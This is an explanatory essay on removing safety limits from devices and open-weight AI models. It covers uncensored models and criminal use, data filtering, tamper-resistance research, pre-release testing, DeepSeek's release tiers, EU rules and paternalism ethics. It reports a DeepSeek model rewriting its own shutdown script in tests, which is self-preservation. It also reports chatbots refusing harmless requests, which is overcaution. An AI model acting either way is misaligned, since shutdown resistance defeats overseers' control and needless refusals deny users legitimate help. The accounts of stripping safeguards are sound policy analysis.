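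*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions posted between March 2023 and January 2025 on a forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Some members complained of "paternalistic" filters and wanted to set their own standards. They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as safer than conventional pornography. Forum members are enthusiasts, and the researchers didn't measure how common each reason was.

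Role-play is also popular with people who use unmodified chatbots. In posts collected for *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), some of these users said they wanted affection missing from their lives, and others wanted to explore sexual interests. If the characters are fictional adults and the conversation stays private, any risk falls mainly on the user.

Forum members also valued privacy. One used a model in therapy work and needed to keep patients' information away from outside companies. Any open-weight model can offer this privacy when run at home, even with its refusals intact. But a cautious model might decline to discuss abuse or suicide, so someone with confidential material on those subjects might want a model that both runs at home and has its refusals removed.

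A more direct reason to remove refusals is that models refuse harmless requests. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. About 28% had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. They made up roughly two thirds of those who had ever been refused. Similar numbers did it for fun, to test the chatbot's limits, or to get specific information. One participant was writing a book and couldn't get a description of a gory scene. Another believed the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

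The survey covered commercial chatbots, so it doesn't show how many of these people would install an uncensored model. It does suggest that curiosity is as common a motive as need. The writer only needed help with a violent scene, but an uncensored model would also help with fraud. The modification that let drone owners fly over runways likewise removed limits unrelated to their complaint.

Security work is a stronger case for uncensored models because it can require material that a public chatbot should refuse to produce. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

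Businesses now sell such models too. According to Gizmodo, a Californian start-up built its AI on a Chinese open-weight model and advertises that it "doesn't say no". 10a Labs reports that another company commissioned an uncensored model from a prolific hobbyist, and that other people published 73 repackaged versions of it. Users can therefore get an uncensored model without altering one themselves.

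Other users object to companies deciding what a model may discuss. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that a few companies' judgements about what is acceptable create "a stifling intellectual climate". This objection is much more persuasive for political opinions than for instructions to make a weapon. Some of Sokhansanj's "unsafe" requests concerned political subjects that Chinese rules restrict. Making a Chinese model discuss those subjects does not remove a protection against injury or fraud.

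### Crimes and criminal offers

Some users want help with crime. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found someone on a hacking forum selling subscriptions to an uncensored AI service that could write malware. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted AI to make scam calls and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. In a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research bombing a building in the United States.

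These cases show criminal interest, but NPR and Markovic don't connect them to a particular victim or attack. Claims made in such places are also unreliable. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers 212 criminal AI services and projects from 2023, some using uncensored models and others jailbroken commercial ones. One service earned more than $28,000 in two months. The researchers paid for it but never received access, so its income is better evidence of fraud against would-be criminals than of harm to the public.

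Even an "uncensored" AI service that works may not use an altered model. Todd reported in August 2026 (*Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*) that a chatbot marketed to criminals as having no guardrails was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a commercial model. Investigators who know only that an offender used "uncensored AI" can't tell whether anyone removed a safety limit from an open-weight model.

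The clearest evidence of harm concerns child sexual abuse material. Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* that fully or partly open-source AI models had led to a major surge in such material online. This material is itself harmful, whereas dangerous instructions cause injury only if someone follows them.

It is less clear how much of the surge results from removing refusals. Some open models were never trained to refuse, and, according to NPR, offenders have also produced such material using popular chatbots with their safeguards in place. Counts of uncensored models don't help much either. Sokhansanj, for instance, left out most image generators, although people routinely alter them, run them at home and use them for pornography and fraudulent deepfakes.

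### What an uncensored model adds

As with the insulin systems, the harm from removing refusals depends on what users could do otherwise. If one model refuses a request, the user can search the web, jailbreak another model, or use one that was never trained to refuse.

Removing a model's refusals may add little for a fraudster who wants a convincing email, because a jailbroken commercial model can write one too. But an uncensored model is more dependable. No company can close the user's account, keep a record of the requests or block a jailbreak that used to work. This matters more to someone running a large fraud than to someone writing a single message.

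Removing refusals increases compliance most for openly harmful requests. In Sokhansanj's tests, unaltered models refused practically all such requests, while altered ones complied with more than 75%. The tests measured whether a model answered, not whether its instructions would have worked. The altered models were mostly versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and others were based on Llama, Mistral, GLM and DeepSeek. All dated from September 2025 or earlier. Much of the 2026 evidence consists of counts and individual cases. For example, 10a Labs classified the models it found without testing what they could do.

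The number of uncensored models is also a poor measure of the danger. About 41% of those 10a Labs counted have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers. Models this size generally know less and make more mistakes than the largest ones, so a single uncensored version of the strongest open-weight model could add more risk than thousands of small ones.

Some members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied argued that bad actors will exist whether or not open models are available. That argument is convincing for professional criminals, who can find another tool or pay someone for help, but less so for impulsive people who might give up after a refusal. Hunter, who has watched demonstrations of altered models, worries most about impulsive users. He told NPR that some of these models respond to talk of building a bomb with cheerful encouragement,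 which could push an isolated person further. A web search doesn't offer that encouragement. But his concern rests on demonstrations rather than known cases, and parents have accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging self-harm too.

The added risk will probably grow as open-weight models improve. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, put them less than a year behind the best closed models, according to NPR. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers say China's adoption of open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States.

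The delay matters in cybersecurity because it gives companies time to use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model that never refuses. In May 2026, NPR named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closed models that were becoming good at writing code to exploit software flaws. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, one should match them by about May 2027, and an uncensored version would probably follow soon after.

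## What developers and governments do about models already released

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts on its own computers. People outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. Its downloads later exceeded three million a month. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

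A hosted model also runs behind filters on the company's servers, and downloading the model doesn't include those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

The developer of an open-weight model has to build in protection before release. After that, anyone who wants to limit the harm has to act on something other than the model, such as the sites that host copies or the people who alter them.

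### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that refuses questions about a dangerous virus may still contain a lot of information about it, and a little retraining can bring that information out. If the model's training data never covered the subject, an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), first removing documents related to biological weapons from the data for some of the models. A keyword search flagged fewer than 10% of the documents. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then checked some of the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computing power used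 for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. On the harder format, which doesn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The retraining ran for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by other methods.

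The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, so an AI agent that can search the web might make up for much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring for a task that involves combining hundreds of papers than for a single fact.

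It is also uncertain how well filtering works on larger models. Casper and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers also reduced dangerous biological knowledge by filtering, but that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the results depend on details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that confines selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer can leave out of the release. So far researchers have shown this only in small models.

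Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of science. It is much less suitable for the crimes that people usually want uncensored models for. Writing a fraudulent email takes the same skill as writing an honest one, and finding a software flaw to exploit is much like finding one to repair. Filtering doesn't make refusals last longer, according to Casper and colleagues. It does make losing them matter less in a few subjects.

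### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. One method, circuit breaking, uses training to scramble the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it protected against ordinary questions about as well as data filtering did. It also stopped models from using dangerous information supplied with the question, which filtering could not do.

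But when the researchers retrained the protected models on general encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while filtering remained as effective as before. A company that retrained a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Combining the two methods helped against several attacks, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the filtered-out information.

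Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have undone even the best methods within several hundred retraining steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that estimate. Part of the gap may come from differences in testing. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a shared set of tests, warns that researchers use such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. Methods that resist longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

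Even a much stronger safeguard against retraining might not stop many people from using altered models. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that raised the cost to $10,000 would deter nearly every individual user from retraining a model, but only one person has to pay, because everyone else can download the result. The cost therefore has to be high enough to discourage the most determined person willing to share an altered copy.

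### Testing an altered version before release

Since developers can't count on refusals surviving, they can remove the refusals themselves before release and see how dangerous the model becomes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the model trained on tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. For hacking, it practised on security challenges.

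The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's test is useful because its staff are probably better at training models than most attackers. But OpenAI set the risk level, ran the test and wanted to release the model, so it was judging its own product. The result also applies only to the training methods of 2025, while attackers can keep trying new ones on the same weights for years.

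Comparing each new model with existing open-weight models can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each model is 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, each difference may seem harmless, but after ten releases the newest is 63% better than the model that started the series (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also review the cumulative change.

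For a while, OpenAI was almost the only developer to test altered versions of its models. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a test of deliberately altered versions. None of the documentation mentioned training models to resist alteration or releasing them in stages. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders had no way to tell.

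In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling model after a similar test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models in biology, chemistry or hacking. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The company describes retraining Inkling to comply with requests, whereas OpenAI had also tried to make its model better at dangerous tasks, so Inkling's test is probably weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

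Willison (2026) complained in *Inkling* that Inkling's model card, the document describing the model and its testing, was much shorter than usual for an American AI company and contained almost nothing of interest about the training data. Without details about that data, other researchers can't check whether the company left out dangerous material.

### Holding back the strongest models

A developer can also keep the weights private, permanently or until the risk seems acceptable. Only this measure leaves the developer in full control.

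Z.AI, a Chinese developer, delayed the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't make the weights harder to alter after release. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, present the release as a good example.

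DeepSeek published a more formal policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews, the company compares each new model with existing ones in all four areas and assigns it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
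|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Written evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's limits, and approval by the committee |

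The policy is a clear improvement on DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025, whose documentation mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. But the upper limit of L1, the tier with the lightest rules, rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek can then release more capable models under those rules, so a series of small increases in capability could pass under this policy too.

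Before publishing any model, DeepSeek also tests it without the filters that protect its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is the right starting point because people who download the model don't get those filters. But refusals are part of the weights, which users can change, so a model can pass this test because it still refuses and then lose its refusals a week after release. TechNode does not mention a test like OpenAI's, which uses retrained versions of the model. Adding one would improve the policy most.

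DeepSeek decides for itself whether it has met its conditions. Its committee has at least seven members from management, product, safety and other teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the top tier. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Withholding a popular model's weights would be the best evidence that DeepSeek intends to keep its promises.

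### Licences and hosting sites

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but many popular models have licences that hardly restrict use. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, and Inkling has the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let people alter a model and share the result, so someone who removes the refusals from one of these models usually hasn't broken its licence.

Stricter terms would mainly affect people who obey them. Tse and colleagues report that the restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy, so the next user may never see them. Restrictive terms can also get in the way of safety work. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers use legal language that hinders good-faith testing of their safeguards, and don't consistently promise not to take action against researchers.

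Hosting sites have more practical power because they can take a model down, which may reduce casual use even when copies survive elsewhere.

Sites that host models first have to find the ones that break their rules. Casper and colleagues note that large sites struggle to do this reliably, partly because new models arrive constantly and testing each one is expensive. Many uncensored models are easy to find because their publishers advertise them as uncensored. If a site banned everything with that label, publishers would probably drop it, and the site would have to examine each model to identify the uncensored ones.

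Researchers are developing ways to identify a model from its weights. Some methods infer which original model a copy comes from, which could help a site recognise a banned model under a new name. Checking all of a large site this way would require comparing millions of pairs of models. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as compression or further training can make current marks undetectable.

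A site also needs a policy on which models to remove. Removing every uncensored model would affect many harmless users. It is much easier to justify removing image generators altered to produce child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. A site with few reviewers would prevent more harm by removing these generators first than by removing every model that will write a violent story.

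### The European threshold for people who alter models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful models must, among other things, test them and report serious incidents. Someone who alters another company's model can also become a provider, but only if the change is large enough.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) use training compute, the total number of calculations that went into training, to measure how much someone has changed a model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Even then, that person only has to document what they changed.

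Removing refusals falls far below this threshold. A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

- The original training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations.
- One third of that is 2 × 10²⁴.
- Someone removes the refusals by retraining the whole model on 10 million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations.

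The modification uses one millionth of the original compute, so the person would have to do about 333,000 times as much retraining to reach the threshold. Ten million tokens is also a high estimate, since Tse and colleagues note that a small number of examples can undo safety training.

Even the much heavier retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would not count. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion the models had been trained on. Reaching one third would have taken roughly 600 times as many.

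The threshold makes sense for its main purpose, which is to spare the many businesses that adapt a model to their own work, such as a hospital that trains one on its medical vocabulary, from the duties of the company that built it. But compute measures the size of a change rather than its effect on safety. Someone who uses little compute to make a model willing to help with fraud would not become a provider, but a company that uses a large amount to teach the same model Finnish could.

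The guidelines may leave some room for exceptions. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and exceeding one third of the compute generally creates a presumption that it does. A regulator could perhaps argue that removing the refusals from a very powerful model changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But such a case would be difficult, because the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the compute threshold.

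Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because any figure low enough to catch the removal of refusals would also catch nearly everyone who adapts a model. A rule about publishing models with their safeguards deliberately removed would be better targeted, but it would need exceptions for researchers and would be hard to enforce against anonymous publishers outside the EU.

### China's unsettled position

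China's policy matters more than most countries' policies because Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model, and state which uses they prohibit. The recommendations rely on users to respect those prohibitions.

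China may adopt stricter rules for open-weight models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that in July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

### The case for open release, and the reply

Supporters of open weights have good reasons to accept some of this risk. Researchers can study a model's internal workings only if they have access to its weights, and Thinking Machines notes that people learned how easy refusals are to remove through this kind of research. Open models also let small companies compete with large ones, and Webster describes them as cheaper, customisable rivals to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending confidential records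 to anyone. A user who has the weights can keep using the same model if the supplier raises its prices, changes the model or closes.

Open models can help defenders too. A company under attack can run one on its own computers and adapt it to its own systems. Thinking Machines admits that nobody knows whether this outweighs the help to attackers, who could use the same model against anyone slow to fix their software. Thinking Machines sells a service for customising models, and DeepSeek and Z.AI have built their businesses partly on open releases, so all three benefit from the policy they defend.

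Critics reply that openness is a means to these benefits and shouldn't be a goal in itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this argument and proposes a tiered approach instead of a choice between open and closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but raises concerns about highly motivated criminals who have both.

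The reply is strongest for research. A developer can give vetted researchers full access to the weights on its own computers without publishing them, although the developer then chooses who examines its model. Hosted services can also provide much of the customisation that small companies want. Privacy and independence are harder to provide this way, because both depend on the user having a copy that the supplier can't monitor or switch off. That also means the supplier can't stop someone who has removed the model's refusals.

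A hospital that needs privacy rarely needs the most capable model. It can use an open-weight model from a year ago, which is already public and can't be withdrawn. Delaying the release of only the strongest models would therefore do such users fairly little harm, as long as the delay ends. It would do more harm to a security team facing attackers who already have something better.

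## The argument that users may take their own risks

Supporters of open-weight models mostly argue that the public benefits from them. People who remove a safety limit from their own device often give a simpler defence, which is that the danger is theirs to accept. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The risk falls on the user.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user expects to be better off than with the alternatives on offer.
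4. Nobody else is entitled to rely on the limit.

Therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the state should prevent the user from removing it.

### Mill and the case against paternalism

The argument comes from the harm principle of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), quotes Mill's rule that society may use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Dworkin finds in it the claims that preventing harm to others can sometimes justify compulsion and that a person's own good never can. The user's argument depends on the second claim, which rejects paternalism, the restriction of people's freedom for their own benefit.

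According to Dworkin, Mill had two reasons for rejecting paternalism. One is that people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and care more about the result. Someone who wears an insulin pump, for example, knows what a hot shower does to her glucose, but the manufacturer that chose one target for everybody doesn't. People sometimes misjudge their own interests, though, so this reason creates only a presumption in their favour. Mill's other reason is that choosing how to live has value in itself, even for someone who chooses badly. Evidence about safety can't easily outweigh that value.

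Joel Feinberg defends a more qualified view in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. He would let the state stop adults from harming themselves only if their choice is not substantially voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, but once he knows about the danger, he may cross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls this view soft paternalism. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold the man back even after the warning.

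The argument applies less directly to manufacturers, because a company that sells a locked pump hasn't forced anyone to buy it. It plausibly applies if the buyer can't realistically do without the product, or if the company alters a product it has already sold, as Tesla did when it shut off features remotely. Even then, the argument implies only that the company shouldn't stop the user, not that it must help or repair whatever breaks.

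### Risk to other people

Outside medicine, the user is usually not the only person at risk. A driver who uses a steering wheel weight also endangers passengers and pedestrians, and a drone pilot near an airport can endanger a planeload of people while safe on the ground.

A defender can reply that nearly everything people do has some effect on others. An insulin user might die and leave children without a parent, or need expensive hospital treatment. If such effects justified interference, no choice would be private. A Rhode Island court upheld a motorcycle helmet law because injured riders might end up living at public expense, but Dworkin considered this reasoning very dubious.

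This reply is convincing for remote and diffuse harms, but not for a definite danger to people nearby. Mill drew roughly the same line. It also matters how much danger the modification adds. A person with type 1 diabetes can have a severe low while driving on any treatment, so a homemade system that makes lows rarer also makes the roads slightly safer. A steering wheel weight adds danger without any such benefit.

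Suppose a woman is alone on a closed private track. She hangs a weight on her steering wheel and reads a book while the car drives laps. She could hurt only herself. If she knows how the car can fail and wants to do it anyway, neither Mill nor Feinberg would let the state stop her. An adult friend who knows about the danger and decides to ride along accepts a share of it, but the woman's eight-year-old son can't. If she then drives home on a public road with the weight still in place, she puts people at risk who never agreed to it.

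### A parent who decides for a child

Suppose a father sets up an open-source insulin system for his six-year-old daughter. She bears the risk of his choice, so he can't defend it by saying that people may take their own risks. But every other treatment has its own dangers, so he can't avoid choosing a risk for her and has to work out which option is best for her.

Writers on the ethics of these systems accordingly treat children as a separate case. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices* (Roberts, Moore and Quigley, 2021) defends doctors who discuss homemade systems with adult patients, but leaves children out of its argument. *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law* (Dickson, Bell and colleagues, 2021) concludes that parents would need compelling reasons to expect results at least as good as those of the approved alternative. That is stricter than the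 standard for adults, who may accept slightly worse control of their own glucose simply because they are tired of managing it. The father's own tiredness still matters, because an exhausted parent makes dosing mistakes.

Dworkin describes parental authority as a wager that the child will later recognise the parent's decisions as wise. The father could therefore ask whether his daughter, as an adult who knew what he knew at the time, would agree with him. A good outcome wouldn't prove that his decision was wise, because he might have been lucky. He should also ask her now. According to *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers*, the international consensus on open-source systems is that children should assent and be involved, and that their welfare should be considered. A fifteen-year-old who wears the pump at school every day can contribute a great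 deal to the decision, though a six-year-old can contribute little.

Doctors may be reluctant to get involved. In Pursuit (2018), a University of Melbourne publication, researchers said they had heard anecdotally that insurers had advised children's diabetes specialists not to support parents who use these systems. If doctors follow such advice, some parents will go ahead anyway, and their children will have the same system with less medical supervision.

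### How much the user has to understand

Feinberg imagines a Mr Roe, who asks a doctor for a drug that the doctor believes will injure him. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, the state may side with the doctor, because Roe is not choosing the injury he would actually suffer. If Roe says he wants the injury, the state may presume that something has impaired his judgement until evidence shows otherwise. The case is hardest when Roe accepts that injury is likely but thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg would generally leave him alone, unless the danger is so great and the pleasure so slight that he probably isn't choosing freely.

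A pump user who believes that the software can't cause an overdose is like the Roe who thinks the drug is harmless. Few users could find a fault by reading the code, and even an expert might not foresee how the program will respond when a particular sensor fails. Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake, any more than it does for drivers. Knowing the facts isn't always enough either. Dworkin admitted that he neglected to fasten his seat belt, although he knew the odds and agreed that his behaviour was irrational. He thought he understood the risk intellectually without feeling it, so another warning would hardly have helped.

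The obvious reply to requiring full understanding is that nobody has it. People with approved pumps don't understand the pumps' software and usually can't inspect it. The Austrian Diabetes Association's *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* points out that open-source systems let users see how the algorithm works, while commercial systems sometimes allow this only to a limited extent.

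Feinberg's later work suggests a more realistic standard. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice need only be "voluntary enough", with a threshold that rises as the possible harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse. An insulin overdose can kill, so the threshold for altering a pump should be high. The user should know, for example, how to notice a sensor stuck on a falsely high reading and what to do about it, which an adult can learn without being a programmer.

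It is less certain whether typical users have learned this. Roberts and colleagues noted in 2021 that most of the evidence came from a small group of early adopters who recorded their own results. They doubted that people who were less engaged with their diabetes, or less comfortable with technology, would do as well. The CREATE trial can't resolve that doubt, because a research team helped the participants.

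Doctors could make users better informed. Diabetes UK, a patient charity, had advised clinicians to support patients who already used a homemade system but not to recommend one or raise the subject. Roberts and colleagues object that patients may stop trusting their doctors if they later discover that the doctors chose not to mention these systems. They also argue that British professional guidance doesn't require doctors to stay silent. It would be unfair to restrict patients for not understanding the risks after discouraging doctors from explaining them.

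### Another product, or more waiting

Feinberg lists five things to consider in judging whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether there is a less risky way to achieve it. Critics of homemade insulin systems can argue from the last of these that the extra risk seems unnecessary, because several approved systems are now on sale.

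But a patient may not be able to get a product that is on the market. In 2021, according to Roberts and colleagues, British patients who bought an approved system themselves paid roughly £2,600 to £3,730 for the equipment and another £1,500 to £2,700 a year for supplies. The National Health Service covered some patients, but others didn't meet its criteria or lived in an area that didn't fund the device. For those who already had a pump and a sensor, the realistic alternative to a homemade system could be to keep adjusting the pump by hand.

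Waiting for an approved system also carries a risk, which people overlook if they compare a homemade system only with a future approved one. If the 14-percentage-point difference in time in range from the CREATE trial lasted for five years, a person who waited that long would spend a total of about 250 more days outside the recommended glucose range.

Drivers and most users of uncensored models can't make the same case, because they lose much less if the limits stay in place. Still, the premise requires only that users expect to be better off by their own standards, and outsiders are poor judges of how much something matters to somebody else. The woman on the private track, for example, may expect to be better off because she enjoys the thrill.

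Mill would not require a user to expect any benefit from a risk that is hers alone. The premise that she expects one is useful mainly as a check on whether she has understood the choice, since people who make themselves worse off by their own standards have probably made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates mistakes about how to reach a goal from disagreements about which goals are worth having. A pump user who wants fewer lows but picks settings that cause more of them has made a mistake about means, and a warning or a temporary block respects what she wants. A user who knowingly accepts a few more mild lows in return for better sleep has different priorities from the manufacturer, and overruling him is much harder to justify.

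### Who may rely on a limit

People can depend on a safety limit on a machine they don't own. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing assuming that drivers are watching the road, and the crew of a firefighting plane descends through smoke assuming that the air below is clear. If every drone owner claimed an exception for one short, careful flight, the planes would have to stay on the ground, even though any one of those flights would probably do no harm.

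Dworkin discusses rules of this kind, which benefit everyone as long as nearly everyone obeys, even though each person would gain by being the exception. Enforcing them isn't paternalism, because it gives the people bound by them something they themselves want. A drone owner who argues that he may take his own risks has therefore misunderstood the objection.

However, people aren't entitled to rely on every limit that happens to protect them. The firefighting crew can expect others to obey the flight restriction, but it has a weaker claim that a particular company's software must enforce it, especially since many drones never had such software.

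Suppose a surveyor has written permission to fly below 50 metres beside an airport between nine and ten in the morning. The controllers have told other pilots, but the manufacturer hasn't answered her request to unlock the zone, so she removes the geofence. Some risk to aircraft remains, but the authority responsible for their safety has accepted it, and nobody is relying on that airspace being empty. After ten, people are relying on it again, and if she hasn't restored the geofence, only her own care keeps the drone out.

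An unlock that expired at ten would have served the surveyor as well as removing the whole geofence. Dworkin argues that a society should always choose the least restrictive way of preventing harm, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. This principle gives manufacturers a reason to provide fast, temporary overrides. It also counts against the surveyor if such an override was available and she removed the geofence anyway.

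Others may rely on a limit even when the risk seems purely personal. A paramedic who finds an unconscious person with a familiar pump may assume that it works as the manual describes. The wearer can deal with this by carrying a card that explains the system, so it is hardly a reason to forbid the modification. A car owner who has disabled the attention check for use on a private track can likewise restore it before selling the car or tell the buyer, and wrongs the buyer only if he does neither.

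### Using a modification and publishing it

Suppose a researcher removes the refusals from an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. She wants to learn how the refusals work, understands what the altered model might produce, and shares neither the model nor its output. The argument supports her choice about as well as it could support anyone's. It is weaker if she then uploads the altered model to a public site, because that could put other people at risk.

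The model is the same, but the argument now depends on how thousands of strangers use it. She can't know whether they understand the model, what they want it for or whom they might hurt. Suppose, for illustration, that one downloader in 10,000 would use it to cause serious harm they couldn't otherwise have caused. With 20,000 independent downloads, the chance that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%, however good her own intentions are.

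Someone who shares a modification might answer that the people who download it are responsible for what they do with it. Mill partly supports this. He thought that people who may do something at their own risk must also be free to advise one another about it, although he was less sure about those who profit from the advice. His argument covers a volunteer who explains an insulin program to other adults with diabetes, but not someone who hands out something that lets strangers injure third parties.

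Mill faced a similar problem with poisons, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, and suggested that sellers record each buyer's name and stated purpose. Similarly, the researcher could publish her findings but share the altered model only with researchers whose identity and purpose she has checked. That would slow some legitimate work but preserve much of the benefit.

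Stopping someone from publishing insulin software needs a different justification, because the people at risk are mostly those who choose to install it. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, in which the state restricts one person to protect others who could protect themselves by choosing not to take part. He suggests it may need stronger reasons than ordinary paternalism, since the person who loses some freedom doesn't get the benefit.

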